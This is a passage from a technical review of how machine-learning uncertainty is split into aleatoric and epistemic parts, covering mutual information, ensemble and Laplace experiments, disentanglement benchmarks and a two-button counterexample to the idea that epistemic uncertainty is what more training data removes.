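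A harder problem with the same formula is that the epistemic variance, σ²/n, depends on the noise variance σ². After the same number of readings, a noisier instrument leaves its user more uncertain about the quantity being measured. Mutual information avoids this problem here because it equals ½ ln(1 + 1/n) nats for any σ. Whether noise increases epistemic uncertainty can therefore depend on the measure used.

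### Proposition 5

Wimmer and colleagues' objection to additivity concerns a learner that has not yet seen any data. It takes four steps:

1. The learner cannot predict the label at all, so total uncertainty should be at its maximum.
2. It knows nothing about θ* either, so epistemic uncertainty should also be at its maximum.
3. If both measures use the same scale, as entropy and mutual information do, these maxima are the same number.
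4. If the parts add up, aleatoric uncertainty is the total minus the epistemic part, which is zero. But the label may well be noisy.

Proposition 5 concludes that total uncertainty cannot be the sum of the other two under these conditions if the aleatoric part is positive.

This does not expose a contradiction in the entropy decomposition. The second step fails for mutual information, which is far below its maximum under a uniform prior, as Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge. The proposition shows that additivity on a common scale is incompatible with an epistemic measure that is highest when the learner knows nothing. Anyone who rejects axiom A2, which requires that maximum, can keep additivity.

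The common scale also causes a practical problem. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* that when a model predicts maximum aleatoric uncertainty for an input, its measured epistemic uncertainty must be zero. With two labels, a conditional entropy of 0.9 bits leaves at most 0.1 bits of mutual information. If a model wrongly predicts that an unfamiliar input is very noisy, its measured epistemic uncertainty for that input will therefore be low.

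Wimmer and colleagues suggest that the difference between total and epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on the true noise. In their account, the difference starts at zero because all the uncertainty is epistemic. As data accumulate, epistemic uncertainty vanishes, and both the total and the difference approach the true noise, the total from above and the difference from below. They also mention weaker alternatives, such as letting the parts sum to more than the total or measuring them on different scales. One earlier proposal for credal sets lets epistemic uncertainty reach twice the aleatoric.

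The lower bound applies to ideal measures, not to the entropies that people compute. For the coin with two heads, total entropy minus mutual information starts at 0.72 bits, although the true noise is zero.

When all the networks in an ensemble make the same error, that error can be counted as noise instead of epistemic uncertainty. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) explain this for regression, where each network predicts a mean and a noise variance. If a network's mean is wrong, the variance that fits the data best is the true noise variance plus the squared error of the mean. With a noise variance of 0.01 and an error of 0.5, the network would learn a variance of 0.26. If the other networks make the same error, they agree with one another and the epistemic score stays low.

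Jiménez and colleagues fitted a deep ensemble to a curve that oscillates rapidly where there is almost no noise. The networks smoothed over the oscillations, and the ensemble's estimates there were high for aleatoric uncertainty and low for epistemic uncertainty. The researchers recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty one could remove. But if the epistemic estimate is too low, subtracting it from a given total leaves a remainder that is too large to serve as a lower bound on the noise.

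Researchers disagree about which part such errors belong to. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of a straight line fitted to a curved relationship. Some researchers call the misfit aleatoric because more data will not remove it, while others call it epistemic because a more flexible model would.

### Ensembles and Laplace approximations under test

Wimmer and colleagues tested whether estimates of the two parts behave as their names suggest. They used three sets of images: the MNIST digits, the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, and synthetic images of rectangles. On these they tested deep ensembles of ten networks and Laplace approximations. For the Laplace approximations, they trained one network and then drew ten more sets of weights from a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights. They also tested random forests and ensembles of small networks on a table with two features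 and four classes. They ran each experiment three times and averaged the scores over the test examples.

They first varied the training set from 1% to 100% of the available examples. They expected total and epistemic uncertainty to start high and fall, and aleatoric uncertainty to rise towards a constant. Total and epistemic uncertainty generally fell, but in three of four cases the aleatoric estimate also started high and fell, most clearly on CIFAR-10. Epistemic estimates were low even when the networks had few examples and performed poorly. The Laplace approximation on MNIST came closest to what they expected.

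The aleatoric estimates fell while the noise in the data stayed the same, so the term does not measure that noise. The fall does not indicate a malfunction, because exact Bayesian inference would also lower the estimate, as it does for the coin with two heads. A learner with a uniform Q over ten labels starts with a conditional entropy of 2.78 bits out of a possible 3.32, but the true noise in CIFAR-10 is low because most of the photographs are easy for people to label. Some of the low epistemic scores also follow from the formula, since mutual information is low even for a uniform Q over ten labels.

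Next they added noise by lowering the resolution of the images, moving the four classes in the table closer together, or replacing some labels at random. They expected the aleatoric estimate to rise and the epistemic one to rise somewhat. The aleatoric estimate rose, but the epistemic one stayed very low and almost constant, even for images of 3 by 3 pixels, where accuracy collapsed. The Laplace approximation on MNIST again differed, as its epistemic estimate rose at the lowest resolutions, while its aleatoric estimate stayed small and fell between 10% and 5% resolution. The low epistemic scores are hard to count as errors, because thousands of blurred training images may be enough for a network to learn that such images cannot be told apart.

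In the last test, Wimmer and colleagues trained networks to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on nearly square shapes. They expected mainly aleatoric uncertainty. The ensemble's results roughly matched this expectation, but with the Laplace approximation most of the uncertainty was epistemic. Either result is defensible, since a square is ambiguous between the two classes and also unlike anything in the training set. They also tested the networks on random polygons, which should have raised the epistemic part. With the Laplace approximation, almost only that part rose, while with the ensemble both parts did. Total uncertainty on these polygons was about five times as high for the Laplace approximation as for the ensemble.

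Wimmer and colleagues conclude that total uncertainty behaves fairly sensibly but that its division into parts often looks implausible. Both methods used the same formula, so their different results on the squares and polygons come from the second-order distributions they supplied to it. The experiments are therefore better evidence against those distributions than against the formula.

### Does a high correlation mean that the split has failed?

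If the two terms measured different things, one might expect them to rank inputs differently. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh tested this in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) by reimplementing nineteen methods and running them on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with a thousand labels. Seven of the methods give only a single score. For the other twelve, they decomposed the uncertainty and calculated the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, which is 1 if both put the test images in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

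On ImageNet, the correlation between the two terms ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 across all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.88 for eleven of them. A different decomposition formula gave similarly high correlations, and artificially adding epistemic uncertainty to the data did not lower them much. Mucsányi and colleagues concluded that the two terms hardly capture different kinds of uncertainty.

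They considered whether noise and ignorance really do occur together. ImageNet has fewer ambiguous images than clear ones, so networks should know less about the ambiguous ones. To estimate this unavoidable correlation, they compared human annotators' disagreement about each image with the networks' epistemic scores, and found a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between two scores, the entropy of an ordinary network's prediction and a distance from the training data within the network's internal representation.

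Neither figure answers the question. Almost every score in the benchmark, including those meant for aleatoric uncertainty, had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with annotator disagreement. A value of 0.45 is about as high as any score reached in this comparison, so the true correlation could be higher. The second figure shows that two scores can differ, but not that either is right. The distance-based score detected unfamiliar images best, but it was trained on image corruptions as severe as those in the test, and its advantage disappeared when the severity changed.

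In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues answer that the true components can themselves be strongly correlated, for instance when a predictor makes most of its mistakes on ambiguous inputs. Accurate estimates would then have to be correlated too. They measured the true components on datasets with many human labels per image. They used the entropy of the annotators' labels as the noise, and the network's regret (its extra loss compared with the best possible prediction) as the epistemic part. On CIFAR-10H, which adds about fifty labels to each CIFAR-10 test image, the correlation was 0.87, almost as high as the 0.88 that Mucsányi and colleagues took as a sign of failure.

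Part of the 0.87 may come from training the networks on one label per image, which encourages confident predictions. A confident prediction has high regret when the annotators disagree. On a set of other image collections, the correlation was at most 0.62, so an estimated correlation of 0.9 would still be suspicious there. The reply shows that a high correlation does not prove failure, but it does not show that the estimates are good. Paplhám and colleagues add that the separation cannot be tested on most current datasets, because total risk and regret rank their inputs in much the same order.

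Arithmetic alone also couples the two terms in small ensembles. Suppose nine of ten networks are certain that a photograph shows a cat, and the tenth gives a 1% probability to a dog. The total is 0.0114 bits, of which 0.0081 is aleatoric and 0.0033 epistemic. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, prove that with two labels this kind of arrangement has the largest possible epistemic share for a given small total. With ten networks, therefore, at most 29% of this total can be epistemic. With a thousand networks, all of it could be epistemic, if one were certain of a dog and the rest of a cat.

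For an ensemble of N networks, this restriction applies only when the aleatoric part is at most 1/N bits, or 0.1 bits for ten networks. Many test images fall in that range because modern networks make confident predictions. When Christensen and colleagues trained larger networks, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20%, and it rose again when they added more networks to the ensemble. They do not claim that the restriction is the only cause.

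*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) reports that the rank correlation between the two estimates reached 0.91 for one model, and that correlations fell when the most uncertain samples were left out. The paper interprets this drop as a sign that the models do distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. But leaving out samples with high total uncertainty narrows the range of both parts, which tends to lower a correlation whether or not the models distinguish the two kinds.

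A fairer test subtracts the true correlation between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty from the estimated one. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, including Mucsányi, did this for 17 regression methods in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026). They took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated outcomes from random functions with known noise, so they could calculate how uncertain an ideal learner would be at each point. The true noise and the true posterior variance had an average rank correlation of 0.42. The estimated correlation was 0.36 for deep ensembles and 1.00 for one tree-based method.

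Wizgall and colleagues conclude that, by this standard, the entanglement is less severe than the 2024 benchmark suggested. If the epistemic target also includes the predictor's own bias, the estimates are generally more correlated than the true values, by 0.10 for deep ensembles. Estimates with a suitable correlation can also be inaccurate. Across the methods, the rank correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. Because the study covers only regression, it measures epistemic uncertainty by variance and does not test mutual information.

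### Changing one kind of uncertainty at a time

De Jong and colleagues also reject correlation as a test of the split, for the same reason as Paplhám and colleagues. They propose changing the amount of data and the amount of noise separately and checking which estimate changes. In one experiment they train networks on between 1% and 100% of a dataset, which should change only the epistemic estimate. In the other they randomise between 0% and 100% of the labels, which should change only the aleatoric estimate.

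They use the network's error rate to track how much real uncertainty each experiment adds. Let a and e be the average aleatoric and epistemic estimates, and let ρ be the ordinary (Pearson) correlation with the error rate across the steps of an experiment. The Uncertainty Disentanglement Error is

UDE = ¼ ( |ρ_noise(a) − 1| + |ρ_data(e) − 1| + |ρ_data(a)| + |ρ_noise(e)| ),

where the subscript names the experiment. A perfect method scores 0. One that reports total uncertainty under both names scores 0.5 if the total tracks the error rate perfectly, because it passes the first two tests and fails the others completely.

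De Jong and colleagues tried four ways of generating varied predictions on two image datasets, one of wine measurements and one of brain recordings. They compared the entropy decomposition with the Gaussian logits method, which computes the aleatoric part from the variance the network predicts for its raw scores.

| Source of the predictions | Average UDE, Gaussian logits | Average UDE, entropy decomposition |
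|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.729 | 0.460 |
| DropConnect (switches off random connections) | 0.564 | 0.459 |
| Flipout (learns a distribution over some weights) | 0.507 | 0.363 |
| Deep ensemble of ten networks | 0.590 | 0.434 |

The entropy decomposition did better in every row, but three of its four averages are not far below 0.5. Its estimates usually changed with the uncertainty they were meant to measure, and the errors arose mainly because they also changed with the other kind.

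The clearest result for mutual information comes from a deep ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet. Its epistemic estimate had a correlation of 0.97 with the error rate as the amount of data changed, but only 0.015 as the label noise changed. The aleatoric estimate tracked noise almost perfectly, but it also had an absolute correlation of 0.95 with the error rate when only the amount of data changed. This failure accounts for nearly all of the ensemble's UDE of 0.248. Even an exact Bayesian learner could fail this part of the test, because the aleatoric estimate is an average over current beliefs and has to change as those beliefs improve.

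Whether the aleatoric estimate rises or falls with more data depends on how the networks are trained. It usually rose in the main experiments of de Jong and colleagues, whereas Wimmer and colleagues mostly saw it fall. De Jong and colleagues trained for more epochs on smaller datasets. This may explain the difference, since a network that has memorised a few images tends to be confident in all its predictions.

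Starting from a pretrained network also matters. Three networks that started from the same ImageNet weights and were then trained on CIFAR-10 had a UDE of 0.545, compared with 0.332 for networks trained from scratch. The pretrained networks disagreed little, and each estimate responded strongly to the wrong kind of uncertainty. De Jong and colleagues suggest that this may explain some of the 2024 benchmark's results, because its ImageNet networks were pretrained. It cannot explain all of them, because the benchmark's CIFAR-10 networks were trained from scratch and their estimates were just as highly correlated.

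UDE uses correlation, which does not measure the size of a change, so an aleatoric estimate that drifts slightly but steadily as data are added gets the same penalty as one that doubles. The score also uses averages over a whole test set. De Jong and colleagues want the split to help a user decide whether to ask an expert about an unfamiliar object or take a new picture of a hidden one, but they acknowledge that a low UDE does not guarantee the right answer for any single image.

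## Does mutual information measure what more data would remove?

When a model's beliefs are sound, mutual information correctly forecasts, on average, how far a prediction's entropy would fall with unlimited data. But the forecast can be badly wrong for a particular input, and it doesn't account for where the new data would come from. Many users treat mutual information as this forecast because researchers often describe it as the part of a prediction's uncertainty that more data can reduce.

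The coin with a uniform Q has a total uncertainty of 1 bit and a mutual information of 0.28 bits. Unlimited tosses would reduce the total to the coin's true noise, a drop of 1 bit for a coin with two heads and 0 bits for a fair coin. The average drop over every coin the learner considers possible is 0.28 bits, but the drop is close to that average only for coins that land on one side about four times in five.

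### Seven quantities with two names

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the aleatoric-epistemic distinction has room for only two concepts, while researchers use it for many more. They trace much of the confusion to the papers that made the terms popular, including Kendall and Gal's. Those papers attach several quantities to each word:

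| Name in use | Quantity | Why it is a separate quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Entropy of the prediction after unlimited data | It depends on the model as well as on the data. |
| Aleatoric | Entropy of the process that generates the training data | The model's final prediction need not match this process. |
| Aleatoric | Entropy of the process that generates the test data | The final prediction need not match this process either. |
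| Aleatoric | Conditional entropy | It only estimates the entropy after unlimited data. |
| Epistemic | Drop in the prediction's entropy between now and unlimited data | It depends on which data arrive. |
| Epistemic | Entropy of the model's parameters | Different parameters can give the same prediction. |
| Epistemic | Mutual information | It only estimates the drop. |

Some of these are equal in simple cases. For a Bayesian who keeps tossing one coin, the first three rows all equal the entropy of a single toss. They differ if, for example, hurried annotators label the training photographs and specialists label the test photographs. With unlimited training data, a network would learn to reproduce the annotators' noise, and its predictions would be too uncertain for the specialists' labels.

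### Reducible by which data?

Bickford Smith and colleagues define reducible uncertainty by what happens when new data arrive. Let pₙ be the model's prediction after n training examples and h(pₙ) its uncertainty. (They derive h from the loss that the prediction will incur, and logarithmic loss gives entropy.) After m more examples, the uncertainty has fallen by

h(pₙ) − h(pₙ₊ₘ),

which can be negative. The result depends on which examples arrive, and that depends on how somebody collects them. The definition therefore fixes a collection policy π and averages over the data that the real world, rather than the model, would produce under that policy:

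EUR(π, m) = E[h(pₙ) − h(pₙ₊ₘ)].

As m grows without limit, the expected uncertainty reduction (EUR) becomes the reducible part of h(pₙ), and the average uncertainty that remains is the irreducible part.

The definition requires a loss, a learning method and a policy, but no second-order distribution. A single ordinary network always has a mutual information of zero, yet it can have plenty of reducible uncertainty, which one could detect by retraining it on more data and comparing the predictions. The policy stops mattering only if the model is Bayesian and correctly specified, the updating is exact, and the policy samples densely from the whole range of inputs.

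Nobody has unlimited data, so Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating the drop for a finite number m of new labels, such as the next batch. Even this requires simulating future labels with a model, and usually approximating how the learner would update on them. They expect both approximations to get worse as m grows, which would make the drop hardest to estimate for unlimited data.

### How good is the forecast?

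Mutual information does estimate the long-run drop in a precise sense. A Bayes estimator is the guess that minimises a person's expected loss according to their own beliefs. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that mutual information is a Bayes estimator of the drop, by an argument with four steps:

1. Someone who must guess an unknown number, and who pays the squared error, does best to guess the average of their beliefs about it. This is a textbook result, which they restate as Proposition 1.
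2. Suppose that unlimited data would lead an exact Bayesian learner to a single parameter setting. The entropy of the prediction would then be the entropy of the label under that setting.
3. The learner does not know which setting it will be, and its current beliefs about that are its posterior. Its best guess of the eventual entropy is therefore the average over the posterior, which is the conditional entropy (Proposition 4).
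4. The learner knows its current entropy. Subtracting the conditional entropy from it gives the best guess of the drop, which is mutual information (Proposition 5).

"Best" here means having the lowest expected squared error under the learner's own beliefs, so a learner with poor beliefs gets a poor estimate. Under absolute error, the best guess would be the median drop instead of the mean. For the coin with a uniform Q, the median is 0.19 bits and the mean is 0.28 bits.

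Proposition 6 concerns a different target, how much one more label will teach the learner about its parameters. Mutual information equals this gain if the model generates the label, but the true gain uses a label from the real process. If the training labels are independent draws from one process, and the model is meant to approximate that process, mutual information is also a Bayes estimator of the true gain.

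Bickford Smith and colleagues used two small simulations to test how well mutual information estimates the true one-step gain and the long-run drop. One model learned the bias of a fair coin, and the other learned the mean and variance of normally distributed numbers. The researchers gave each model 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 observations, repeated this with 50 random seeds, and measured the squared difference between mutual information and each target. Both errors shrank with more observations, and mutual information was closer to the one-step gain than to the long-run drop. Inference was exact and each model could represent the truth, so the errors arose only because a model with little data simulates future data poorly.

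The values are easy to calculate for a fair coin if the learner starts from a uniform Q:

| Tosses seen | Mutual information (bits) | True gain from one more toss (bits) | Long-run drop in entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.279 | 0.279 | 0 |
| 1 head | 0.197 | 0.123 | −0.082 |
| 6 heads, 4 tails | 0.058 | 0.054 | −0.020 |
| 52 heads, 48 tails | 0.007 | 0.007 | −0.001 |

After one head, the learner gives heads a probability of two thirds, with an entropy of 0.918 bits. Further tosses would reveal that the coin is fair and raise the entropy to 1 bit. Mutual information is never negative, so it cannot indicate such a rise. It is a better guide to how much the learner will learn from the next toss, although here it overstates that amount by more than half.

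In trained networks, mutual information has also underestimated how much entropy more data would remove. Bickford Smith and colleagues point to Wimmer and colleagues' experiments with small training sets, in which mutual information was far below the drop in entropy after the networks got more data. The total entropy before the extra data would have been a more accurate estimate of that drop. The networks only approximate Bayesian inference, so these experiments do not test the propositions directly.

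### Why does the score still help to choose data?

If mutual information is a poor forecast of the long-run drop in uncertainty, its success in active learning needs another explanation. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested active learning in setups from their earlier work where total entropy had estimated that drop better than mutual information. If the size of the drop determined which labels were most useful, requesting labels for the inputs with the highest total entropy should have produced better predictions. In their experiments, choosing inputs by mutual information produced better predictions.

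They suggest that this is because active learning is designed to be shortsighted. The system requests one label or a small batch, retrains, and chooses again, so it benefits from an estimate of how much it will learn from the next label. They do not claim that mutual information always estimates this short-run gain better than the long-run drop. Another, simpler reason may be that a selection rule only has to rank the candidates, so a score that is too high or too low by a similar amount for all of them can still pick the right ones.

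The short-run gain is still in knowledge about parameters, some of which may not affect the predictions a user cares about. Bickford Smith and colleagues report that choosing labels by how much they reveal about those predictions can work even better. Mutual information's advantage over total entropy also varies between tasks, and it was small in Gal, Islam and Ghahramani's handwritten-digit experiment.

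### A bit that training data never remove

Proposition 5 assumes that the data will eventually determine the parameters. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a problem in which the data never determine them.

Suppose a box has two buttons. The left button lights a red or a green lamp at random. The right button always lights the same lamp, which the manufacturer chose by tossing a fair coin. A learner observes any number of presses of the left button and must then predict which lamp the right button will light. In Young's version, the input X is 0 or 1, all the training data have X = 0, and their labels are fair coin flips. A hidden bit J, also a fair coin flip, determines the label when X = 1.

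Pressing the left button reveals nothing about J, so the learner still gives each colour a probability of one half, and its total uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing J would remove all of that uncertainty, so the conditional entropy is zero and the mutual information is 1 bit. It stays at 1 bit however many times the learner presses the left button, but a single press of the right button reveals J and reduces it to zero. This result is Young's Theorem 1.

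For the right button, Q puts half its weight on "certainly red" and half on "certainly green". A learner that knows its coin has the same face on both sides, but not which face, has the same Q. One more toss of that coin removes the full bit, while one more press of the left button removes nothing. Any score computed only from Q, including mutual information, gives both learners the same value, so it cannot predict the effect of more training data in both cases.

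Theorem 2 adds some noise. Suppose the right button lights the wrong lamp 10% of the time. Mutual information is then 0.531 bits, because the learner is in the same position as someone who averages two networks that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Presses of the left button still leave it unchanged. One press of the right button lowers it to 0.211 bits on average. For a wrong-lamp probability of ε, Young proves that k presses bring it below ρᵏ nats, where

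ρ = 2√(ε(1 − ε)).

With 10% noise, ρ is 0.6, so after ten presses less than 0.009 bits remains.

Real training data rarely exclude a region completely. Young therefore lets a fraction η of the observations come from the right button. Mutual information eventually falls to zero for any positive η, so the counterexample is exact only when η is zero. But if one observation in 10,000 comes from the right button, at least a quarter of the mutual information remains after 7,800 observations. A user who can collect only limited data would hardly notice the difference from a region with no data at all.

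### Three kinds of uncertainty

Theorem 3 follows from the two-button example. It concerns two claims that are common in the field:

- Epistemic uncertainty equals mutual information.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the part that vanishes with more training data.

The whole bit is epistemic under the mutual-information claim but not under the training-data claim. If all uncertainty is either epistemic or aleatoric, the training-data claim implies that the bit is aleatoric. But the conditional entropy is zero, so there is no aleatoric uncertainty. Therefore, no classification can satisfy both claims in every problem.

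The proof does not depend on whether mutual information satisfies Wimmer and colleagues' axioms. It would also work for other measures that count the hidden bit as epistemic uncertainty. Someone can keep the formula and give up the claim that epistemic uncertainty is what more training data would remove, or keep that claim and call the uncertainty about the bit aleatoric, even though pressing a button once would remove it.

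Young instead gives up the division into two kinds. Reducibility depends on the uncertainty together with an acquisition class, meaning the set of ways in which somebody is allowed to collect data. If the allowed class contains only further draws from the training distribution, some epistemic uncertainty may remain that a wider class could remove. This gives three kinds:

| Kind | What removes it | Example |
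|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Nothing, not even knowledge of the hidden quantity | The next toss of a coin known to be fair |
| Sample-reducible epistemic | More data from the same source | The unknown bias of a coin that one can keep tossing |
| Mechanism-reducible epistemic | Data from a different source | The colour of the right button's lamp, for someone who has only pressed the left one |

The sample-reducible part is the current mutual information minus the lowest average value that more data from the same source could reach. The mechanism-reducible part is the further reduction available from the wider class. If some mutual information would remain even with the wider class, the three parts do not add up to the total. This would happen if the right button were sealed, because nobody could then learn the colour.

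The classification matters because sample-reducible uncertainty is a reason to collect more data, while mechanism-reducible uncertainty is a reason to collect different data. Young adds that the usual calibration checks, which compare predicted probabilities with observed frequencies, would not reveal the problem. A learner that gives red a probability of one half is perfectly calibrated over many such boxes.

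### How much is one observation worth?

Theorem 4 gives the exact amount by which a new observation lowers mutual information on average. Write Y for the label to predict, J for the hidden quantity and Z for the new observation. The information that Y and Z together give about J can be split in two ways:

I(J; Y, Z) = I(J; Z) + I(J; Y | Z)

I(J; Y, Z) = I(J; Y) + I(J; Z | Y).

Setting the right-hand sides equal and rearranging gives

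I(J; Y) − I(J; Y | Z) = I(J; Z) − I(J; Z | Y).

The left-hand side is the average drop in mutual information. The right-hand side is the information Z gives about J, minus the information Z would give about J if Y were already known. All the terms depend on the data seen so far. For a press of the noiseless right button, the two right-hand terms are 1 bit and zero, so the press reduces mutual information by 1 bit on average. For a press of the left button, both terms are zero.

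An observation can therefore reveal a lot about the hidden quantity but do little to improve the prediction, which is a problem for anyone who chooses data by information gain alone. If the labels depend on one another only through J, the right-hand side simplifies to the mutual information between Z and Y, which Bickford Smith and colleagues' prediction-oriented method also maximises.

The right-hand side can also be negative. Suppose J and Y are independent fair coin flips, and Z indicates only whether they match. Before the learner sees Z, knowing J would not help to predict Y, so mutual information is zero and the full bit of uncertainty about Y is aleatoric. After the learner sees Z, knowing J would determine Y, so mutual information is 1 bit. The learner is still just as uncertain about Y, but all of that uncertainty is now classed as epistemic.

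Young finds the same effect with familiar data in a regression problem. The model allows for two families of random curves that behave identically between −3 and 3, where all the training inputs lie, but vary by different amounts outside that range. At an input of 4, average mutual information between the family and the outcome rose at every step, from 0.0115 nats with two training points to 0.0145 with 32. At an input of 8, it stayed at 0.1155 nats to the reported precision, because the training data provide almost no information about the curve that far away.

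The increase depends on which quantity is treated as hidden. Here J is only the choice of family, so ignorance about which curve in the family is the true one counts as aleatoric uncertainty. Training data reduce that ignorance a little, so each family's prediction becomes sharper, the two predictions become easier to tell apart, and mutual information about the family rises. Young's formal definition of a predictive problem assumes that labels are independent once J is known, which is true of the two buttons but not of the curves.

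In deep learning, Θ usually stands for all the weights, which determine the whole function. With exact Bayesian inference, more data then cannot raise mutual information on average under the model's own predictions, because the conditional entropy stays the same on average and the total entropy cannot rise. Particular data can still raise it if they are unexpected. The claim that familiar data increase epistemic uncertainty is correct for Young's curves but does not carry over to a Bayesian neural network when Θ is all the weights.

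Young also uses the result to build a statistical test for problems where the candidate families are known. If training data carry no information about the family, average mutual information cannot fall as more data are added, so a significant fall rules out that possibility. The test detected a fall in all ten runs with informative data and in none of the ten with uninformative data. A flat curve is inconclusive because a slow decline can look flat.

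### Weights that data cannot identify

A network's weights can also remain uncertain after unlimited data has settled all its predictions. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) studies this in networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and multiplies the result by an outgoing weight. Swapping two hidden neurons together with their weights leaves the network's output unchanged, so a network with five different hidden neurons has 120 arrangements that no data can distinguish.

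In a network with more neurons than it needs, two neurons can also produce the output of one. If one produces a share c of that output and the other produces 1 − c, each has the original neuron's incoming and outgoing weights multiplied by the square root of its share. Their combined output is the same for every c. The sum of the squared weights is also the same, so the usual penalty on large weights does not favour any particular split.

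Rügamer derives how the shares are distributed once the data have fixed the function. For a network with five inputs and two neurons that share the work of one, c has a mean of one half and a standard deviation of 0.19, even with infinite data. In experiments with 64 to 16,384 examples, networks of the correct size converged to the true function while the variance of their weights stayed the same. That variance vanished when Rügamer considered only one arrangement of the neurons.

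Mutual information is zero here because all the remaining weight settings give the same predictions. Rügamer considers this a limitation of measures based on predictions, and adds the variance of the weights to capture what they miss. But zero is correct for a forecast of the label, since nothing about the prediction remains to be learned. The example counts against measuring epistemic uncertainty by the entropy of the parameters, one of the meanings Bickford Smith and colleagues list.

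The remaining variance does matter to methods that work directly on the weights. When a network learns a series of tasks, some methods protect the weights that seem important for earlier tasks. Rügamer found that uncertainty from interchangeable weights distorted these estimates of importance and made the updates too restrictive. The exact results cover networks with one hidden layer and a Gaussian prior, and deeper networks have additional symmetries that the theory does not describe.

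Young describes Rügamer's case as the dual of the two-button problem. Both involve uncertainty that data cannot remove. In the two-button problem this uncertainty affects only the prediction, whereas in Rügamer's networks it has no effect on the prediction, and mutual information correctly excludes it.

### Does anyone hold the definition literally?

Young expects most practitioners to reply that by "reducible" they mean reducible in principle by some data, not necessarily by more of the same data. If every possible source of data counts, the right button is included and the contradiction disappears. But then calling uncertainty reducible no longer implies that a larger training set would help.

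Young answers that people still use the literal definition in practice, even if few would defend it. Researchers validate an epistemic score by showing that it falls as the training set grows, as Kendall and Gal did with their depth-estimation network. In one popular method, the decline is built into the formula. Young also cites active-learning systems that sample more data when epistemic uncertainty is high.

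The example about active learning is less convincing. BALD requests a label for the high-scoring input, not for another random draw from the training distribution. In the two-button problem, it would score the left button at zero and the right button at 1 bit, and it would choose correctly if the right button were available. Young's criticism applies to anyone who responds to a high score by collecting more data from the training distribution.

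Others had already questioned the definition without giving a formal counterexample. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, note that reducibility depends heavily on what one defines as knowledge, and compare the dispute to the one between frequentist and Bayesian statisticians. *JUCAL* (2026) treats the usual descriptions as a guide to intuition rather than as definitions, and points out that measuring additional features of each input can reduce even aleatoric uncertainty. For instance, a disease may look random given only a patient's age but become predictable given a blood test.

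In *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) conclude that popular definitions of the two terms directly contradict each other. They propose treating uncertainties as a spectrum and choosing among them according to the practical task. In their position paper on language-model agents, they similarly argue that two categories are too few for a system that interacts with its user.

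Sale, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) defend the distinction in *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning*. According to Alamri and colleagues, the paper argues that the distinction always depends on a stated setup, which specifies whether the data, the features or the class of models may change, so the same uncertainty can be aleatoric in one setup and epistemic in another. On this view, the alleged failures are "better understood as flaws of particular mathematical frameworks".

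This defence fits the two-button problem well, because the bit is irreducible if the setup allows only the left button and reducible if it allows both. Young's classification is also relative to a setup, so the disagreement is largely about whether to keep two words or introduce a third. The defence works less well for mutual information, which has no term for the setup and equals 1 bit in either case.

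Alamri and colleagues agree that the two terms make sense once the setup is explicit, and they extend the question from data to other resources. They trained classifiers on a problem with a curved boundary between two classes and known label probabilities. With few examples, a sufficiently flexible network was overconfident, and its average predictive entropy rose towards the true noise as the training set grew. Logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary, remained more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted no matter how much data it got. Networks with only one or two neurons per hidden layer had the same excess uncertainty after 20,000 examples. Someone who could vary only the amount of data would have mistaken this excess for noise, but widening the networks removed it.

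## Do neural networks estimate the mutual information correctly?

Deep ensembles often estimate mutual information badly because they measure how much predictions vary between training runs. That variation can vanish while the true mutual information stays large, and it can depend on how spread out the initial weights are. For language models, the usual estimators detect errors well when every question has one right answer, but do little better than chance when questions have several.

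One can write down the exact posterior for a coin or the two-button box. For a neural network, some procedure has to supply a set of predictions, and the ensemble formula then estimates the mutual information of whatever distribution they come from. A deep ensemble varies only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. A Bayesian posterior weights each possible network by its prior probability and its fit to the data, but nothing in ordinary training makes networks appear in those proportions. Wimmer and colleagues used the same formula with ensembles and with Laplace approximations, and got very different estimates for the same polygons.

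### When training removes the disagreement

Young proves two theorems about what ensembles measure. The first, Theorem 5, concerns predictors that learn from many small problems instead of one. Such a predictor takes a whole dataset and a query as input, so it can handle a new dataset without further training. Examples are prior-fitted networks, which train on datasets simulated from a prior, and models that learn from examples in their prompt.

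Suppose such a predictor trains on many two-button boxes. In half of them, the right button lights the red lamp 90% of the time and the green lamp 10% of the time, and in the other half these odds are reversed. For each box, the predictor is given the results of some presses of the left button and must predict which lamp the right button will light. The left button's results carry no information about the right button, so the prediction with the lowest average loss is one half for each colour. With enough training, every network in the ensemble learns this prediction, whatever its seed. The networks then agree completely and the estimated mutual information is zero, although the true value is still 0.368 nats (0.531 bits).

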